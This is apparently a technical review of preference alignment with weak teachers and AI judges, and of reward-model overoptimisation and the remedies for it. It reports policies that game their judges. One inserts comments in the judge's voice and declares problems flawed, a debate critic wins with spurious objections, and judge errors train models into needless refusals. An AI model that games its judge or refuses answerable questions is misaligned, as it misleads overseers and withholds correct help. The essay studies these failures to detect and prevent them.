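Teachers can be very small: in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used models with 125 million and 500 million parameters to label data for policies with up to 14 billion. They trained each teacher as a Bradley–Terry reward model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset, used it to label the remaining pairs, and trained the policy on the newly labelled pairs with DPO. They weighted each pair's loss by 2p − 1, where p is the teacher's probability for the answer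 it ranks higher, so a pair labelled with 55% confidence gets a weight of 0.1 and one labelled with 90% confidence gets 0.8.

The teachers matched human labels on only 63–69% of pairs, but policies trained on their feedback still scored higher than policies trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. One plausible reason is that a teacher fitted to thousands of labels averages out inconsistencies between individual annotators, and the weighting then reduces the influence of the closest pairs.

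I doubt the size of this advantage because of how the policies were scored. A reward model, rather than people, compared each trained policy with its starting model, and the starting models differed because they had trained on different preferred answers. Afzali and colleagues also tested a 2025 method from Tao and Li, which trained a teacher whose labels matched human ones on about 52% of pairs in Anthropic's data, hardly better than chance. Yet policies trained with that method scored slightly higher on average than policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs. Because the scores barely distinguish human labels from near-random ones, they are weak evidence that a small teacher can replace people. Each result also comes from a single run.

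The teacher's confidence is a good guide only if its confident labels are right. A length-biased teacher is most confident when one answer is much longer than the other, so the weights would give those pairs more influence. The student can also become confidently wrong where the teacher was unsure. Osooli and colleagues counted such errors on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's data, and found them most common in students whose confidence varied most from pair to pair. They suggest using this spread as an early warning. The link is partly true by definition, since a student whose confidence always stays near 50% cannot make a confident error.

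### Using what the student already knows

The most successful methods take much of their information from the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train on weak labels. The teacher had 500 million parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict preferences between chat answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97% after another five days, for about $18,000.

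One of their methods, which recovered 78%, first asks the pretrained student which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of pair and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such pairs, the combined probability for A is

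(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

and the label becomes A. If the teacher is right on 90% of them, the probability falls to 21% and the label stays B. The student trains on the combined probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate with the trained student's opinions. Another method, which recovered 93%, gives more weight to pairs where the teacher agrees with a signal in the student's internal values. It then adjusts the student until swapping the two answers no longer changes its verdict.

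The agents could score their predictions against the true labels as often as they liked, so part of the 97% may come from overfitting to the test. Their best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's initial judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

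*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports a trial of the Bayesian method with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production data. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's signal about those pairs was too weak to correct many labels, but the researchers had prompted it only for a one-token verdict and think a richer prompt might have worked.

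### A cheap weak judge or fewer labels from a strong one

If judges' errors are random, the choice between a weaker and a stronger judge depends on the price of their labels. By the formula for random flips, a judge that flips 30% of its verdicts needs four times as many labels as one that flips 10%, so the weaker judge is the better buy if each of its labels costs less than a quarter as much. Banerjee and colleagues paid about 0.06 cents for two votes from Qwen-3-32B and about 2 cents for a careful comparison by GPT-5.5. At those prices, the weaker judge would be by far the better buy.

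If the weak judge's errors follow a simple pattern, such as favouring length or formatting, the student will probably learn the pattern, so I would buy fewer labels from the strong judge instead of more from the weak one. The test on 400 human-labelled pairs can reveal such a pattern in either judge. After that, a small trial is more informative than either theorem. The developer trains one student on each judge's labels, at the same total cost, and compares the two students on human labels, including some for prompts from a different source than the training prompts.

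The cost of a weak judge should include the human labels used to train it. The teachers in these preference experiments first learned from human labels, often tens of thousands of them. Afzali and colleagues used 20% of Anthropic's data, about 34,000 pairs, which would cost $44,000 at $1.30 each. The same money would buy about 2.2 million of the 2-cent labels from a strong judge, which needs no such training. A small teacher makes most sense when a developer already has the human labels or can reuse the teacher for many batches of new answers.

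Weak labels and correct labels can also be used for different parts of training. On some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, then fitted only its final layer to correct ones. This model reached 78% accuracy. Fitting the final layer to correct labels without the weak-label stage gave 72%, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. A developer could use a weak judge's labels for most of the training and keep the trusted labels for fitting the last layer and deciding when to stop. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well for reward models, where weak labels have recovered the least of the performance gap between the weak and strong models.

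## Optimising against the reward model and checking the result

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers correctly and still produce a bad policy. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the reference model contains an invented citation. People would give those answers a reward of −1 and all others close to 0. The reward model agrees about the others but gives answers with invented citations a 5. It misranks only the pairs in which exactly one answer has an invented citation, which are about 0.2% of random pairs.

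Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results. At τ = 1, the share of answers with invented citations rises from 0.1% to 13%. At τ = 0.5, it rises to 96%, the average reward-model score is 4.8 and the average true reward is −0.96. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more likely, and these include the answers the reward model overestimates most. Training past the point where a higher score means a better answer is called *overoptimisation*, or *reward hacking*.

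### The curve from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Their simplest method was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This moves the answer probabilities a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy. If d is the square root of that distance, the true reward followed

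R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it as d grows. R peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is 2.5 at d = 5, and R is back to zero at d = 10. The table compares this curve with one for a worse reward model.

| Answers sampled | d | R with β = 0.1 | R with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
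| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0 |

The peak comes at about 1,400 samples with the worse reward model, and at more samples than any developer would draw with the better one. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than sampling does. Its curve was R = d(α − β log d), and it used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so values of d can be compared only within one method.

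Gao and colleagues needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. This is close to how RLAIF works. The curves therefore show how far a policy departs from the *labelling model's* preferences. Any difference between that model's preferences and people's is additional, and the experiment could not measure it.

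Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one and reached its peak at nearly the same KL distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty did not improve quality at any given distance and worked much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

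Some of the shortfall is due to chance. If a reward model's errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. If both also follow a bell curve, quality still rises with the score, so the falls in quality that the researchers observed must have had another cause, such as errors that depend on the content of the answer.

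### What later work added

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

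The 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K the KL distance the policy may move, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 log m). With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit on the policy's improvement is 4.94 for 100,000 comparisons and 5.21 for 400,000. Quadrupling the comparisons can halve a reward model's average error, but here it raises the limit by only 5%. If K is only 5, the limit is 3.16 for either number of comparisons.

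The formula suggests letting K grow with log(pM), so a developer with more labels can optimise a little further. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs to train much smaller reward models. The best improvement followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M), but log M fitted almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. Their theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns about one answer from similar ones.

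### When a KL penalty fails

In the example with invented citations, a strong enough penalty would have prevented the damage. If a kind of answer starts with a share q of the probability and scores s points more than the rest, it makes up more than half of the policy's answers once s reaches about τ · log(1/q), where τ is the strength of the penalty. For a share of one in 1,000 that is 6.9τ, so a 5-point advantage is dangerous only if τ is below about 0.7. The reward model's average error is not enough to determine s. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's four-answer problem, where the top-scoring policy fails however much data there is, has the same implication.

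No penalty is strong enough if extreme overestimates are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow. Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t². A policy that gives such answers a probability of 1/t adds at least about 1 to its average score. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the same policy pays far more in KL distance:

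| Overestimate t | Probability the policy gives such answers | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its score with almost no KL penalty by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its other answers stay the same, so people gain nothing. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

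Real reward models looked light-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' tests. The scores of one 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL distance of 13 units and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They think the other condition, that errors are independent of quality, probably doesn't hold. Capping the reward, as a judge's 1-to-10 scale does, rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not the failure in the first example, where a score of 5 was enough.

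### Accurate but slow to teach

A reward model can also fail by separating the policy's answers too little. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers, and a reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in proportion to such differences, so it hardly moves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to

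(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the policy's own answers at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the ranking is. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the ranking.

The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong reward model instead of people to supply the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. During the first passes through the data, training on one inaccurate reward model worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward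 levelled off sooner with the inaccurate model and could then fall.

Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, no single reward model was best for every policy. Training against the one with the highest variance always produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score, but that model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

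### Policies that learned to please a judge

Experiments since 2025 have found overoptimisation when AI judges contribute to the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini checked the answers against the rubric criteria in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, did so in others. Three frontier models from different companies also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect training.

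The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

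Most of the weak judge's mistakes were simple oversights, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the required fact. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

Policies can also learn to address the judge directly. In a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts began inserting comments in the judge's voice. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy fell as the reward rose.

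Switching judges may not expose the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3 models on school mathematics in which the judge passed more and more solutions while accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same errors.

The damage can also fail to show up in the usual statistics. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, had to be strict to teach abstention, so the researchers set it to accept only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be right as the capital of the Roman Republic, and so rejected it. Among 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

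On questions it had not trained on, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly. Its accuracy and overall abstention rate were similar to those of models trained with random rejections. In a further test, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, using a grader that was otherwise as lenient as the answer key. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%, which shows that a dozen bad labels can make a model refuse a whole category of questions if they all concern that category.

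### Training with a critic

A judge might resist misleading answers better if another model pointed out their flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the DeepMind experiment. One policy, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both solver, writing a solution to a mathematics problem, and critic, writing a short objection. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, but the policy soon overtook it.

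For each problem, the judge reads the solution and the critic's objection, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. Suppose a wrong but confident solution would win seven of eight votes without an objection, for a reward of 0.875. If the critic points to a skipped step and the judge then gives the solution only two votes, the reward falls to 0.25. This makes bluffing less rewarding, so solving the problem becomes the better way to win votes. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

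| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, a small gain of two points. With the judge alone, accuracy declined after its peak, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy and the verdicts' relation to the correct answers both lasted much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without correct answers cannot tell where the peak is.

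The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though some objections need more room. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

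The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Letting the solver reply to the critic's objection then raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic, whereas a reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy. The weak judge's critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, so the improvement did not come from both sides arguing better.

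The solver exploited the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions than when it judged one at a time, because in comparisons the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. RLAIF usually relies on such comparisons, so it may have the same problem. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster after the peak. A critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

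The evidence covers only tasks with a final answer that is right or wrong. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one on questions of taste or values. The judge and policy also came from the same model family. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs without a critic, four with one under varying settings, and one with correct answers. Debate also takes longer because half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance.

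### Ensembles, fresh labels, early stopping and rubrics

Other remedies are easier to add to an existing system. An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models or judges and can take the lowest score. If one model gives an invented citation 5 points and two others give it −1, the answer gets −1. This fails if all three overrate the answer. In Yue and Vance's experiment, judges from four laboratories tended to reject the same correct answers. Two models trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they could answer before training.

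Fresh labels on the policy's current answers address a different problem, which is that the reward model has never seen such answers. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and older public ones, all with correct labels:

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on public answers | Reward variance |
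|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Training the reward model on an even mixture of the policy's answers and public ones gains most of the accuracy on the policy's answers and loses almost none on the public ones. Relabelling with an AI judge costs little, but the new labels repeat any bias the judge has.

Early stopping requires nothing extra if the developer knows when to stop, but the training reward cannot show when that is. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward was at or near its highest at the end, long after the panel's scores had peaked. A second judge can help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, on prompts unlike those used in training. A constant gap between their scores can mean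 that one judge gives higher scores in general, but a widening gap is a warning of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction. It treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric, this difference shrinks. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The signal could miss faults the rubric doesn't cover, since it measures only how far the policy has learned to follow it.

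Those faults can be serious. Even with the strong judge in medicine, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing all the ways an answer can be wrong or padded is much harder than listing the facts it should mention.

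Rubrics therefore need criteria for what an answer should leave out, and they need to be supplemented by a comparison of whole answers that ignores the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* also omits some criteria at random in each training step, so that the policy's target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Both methods still need a check from outside the system, because even a repaired rubric will not cover a fault that nobody thought of.

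### Asking people again

The outside check is a new set of human comparisons between the final policy and the starting policy. Annotators see both policies' answers to each new prompt in random order, without knowing which is which. The annotators should not be the people whose labels trained the reward model or corrected the judge, because training may have fitted the policy to those people's particular tastes. Their approval would then overstate everyone else's.

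Suppose the final policy truly wins 55% of comparisons. To tell this from 50% with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the developer needs

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the chance of success. With 780 comparisons, the result is significant if the policy wins at least 418. Larger differences need far fewer comparisons:

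| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,400 |
| 55% | 780 | $1,000 |
| 60% | 190 | $250 |
| 65% | 85 | $110 |

At three minutes each, 780 comparisons take 39 hours of work. Each should use a different prompt, since several verdicts on one pair are not independent. If people judge a fifth of the pairs to be ties, the developer needs about 980 pairs to get 780 verdicts.

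A policy that has been overoptimised past its peak can still beat the starting policy, so the developer should also compare the final policy with an earlier version. Suppose the earlier version beats the starting policy 60% of the time and the final one 55%. Detecting that difference by testing each version against the starting policy takes about 1,500 comparisons per version. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the earlier version would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the final one, so 780 direct comparisons are enough. A developer who uses these comparisons to choose a version needs new ones to measure how good that version is.

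Annotators also need enough time and the right tools. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. On factual or technical prompts, annotators who choose quickly may reward the same polish that fooled the judge.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench are easier to run, but they only measure how often a reward model picks the better of two fixed answers, usually written by other models. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward model that scored best on public answers scored worst on the policy's own. Benchmarks also weight every pair equally, so the reward model in the invented-citation example would score 99.8%, even though optimisation concentrates on the few answers a reward model overrates most.

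Repeatedly tuning against a familiar test set makes it even less informative. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.
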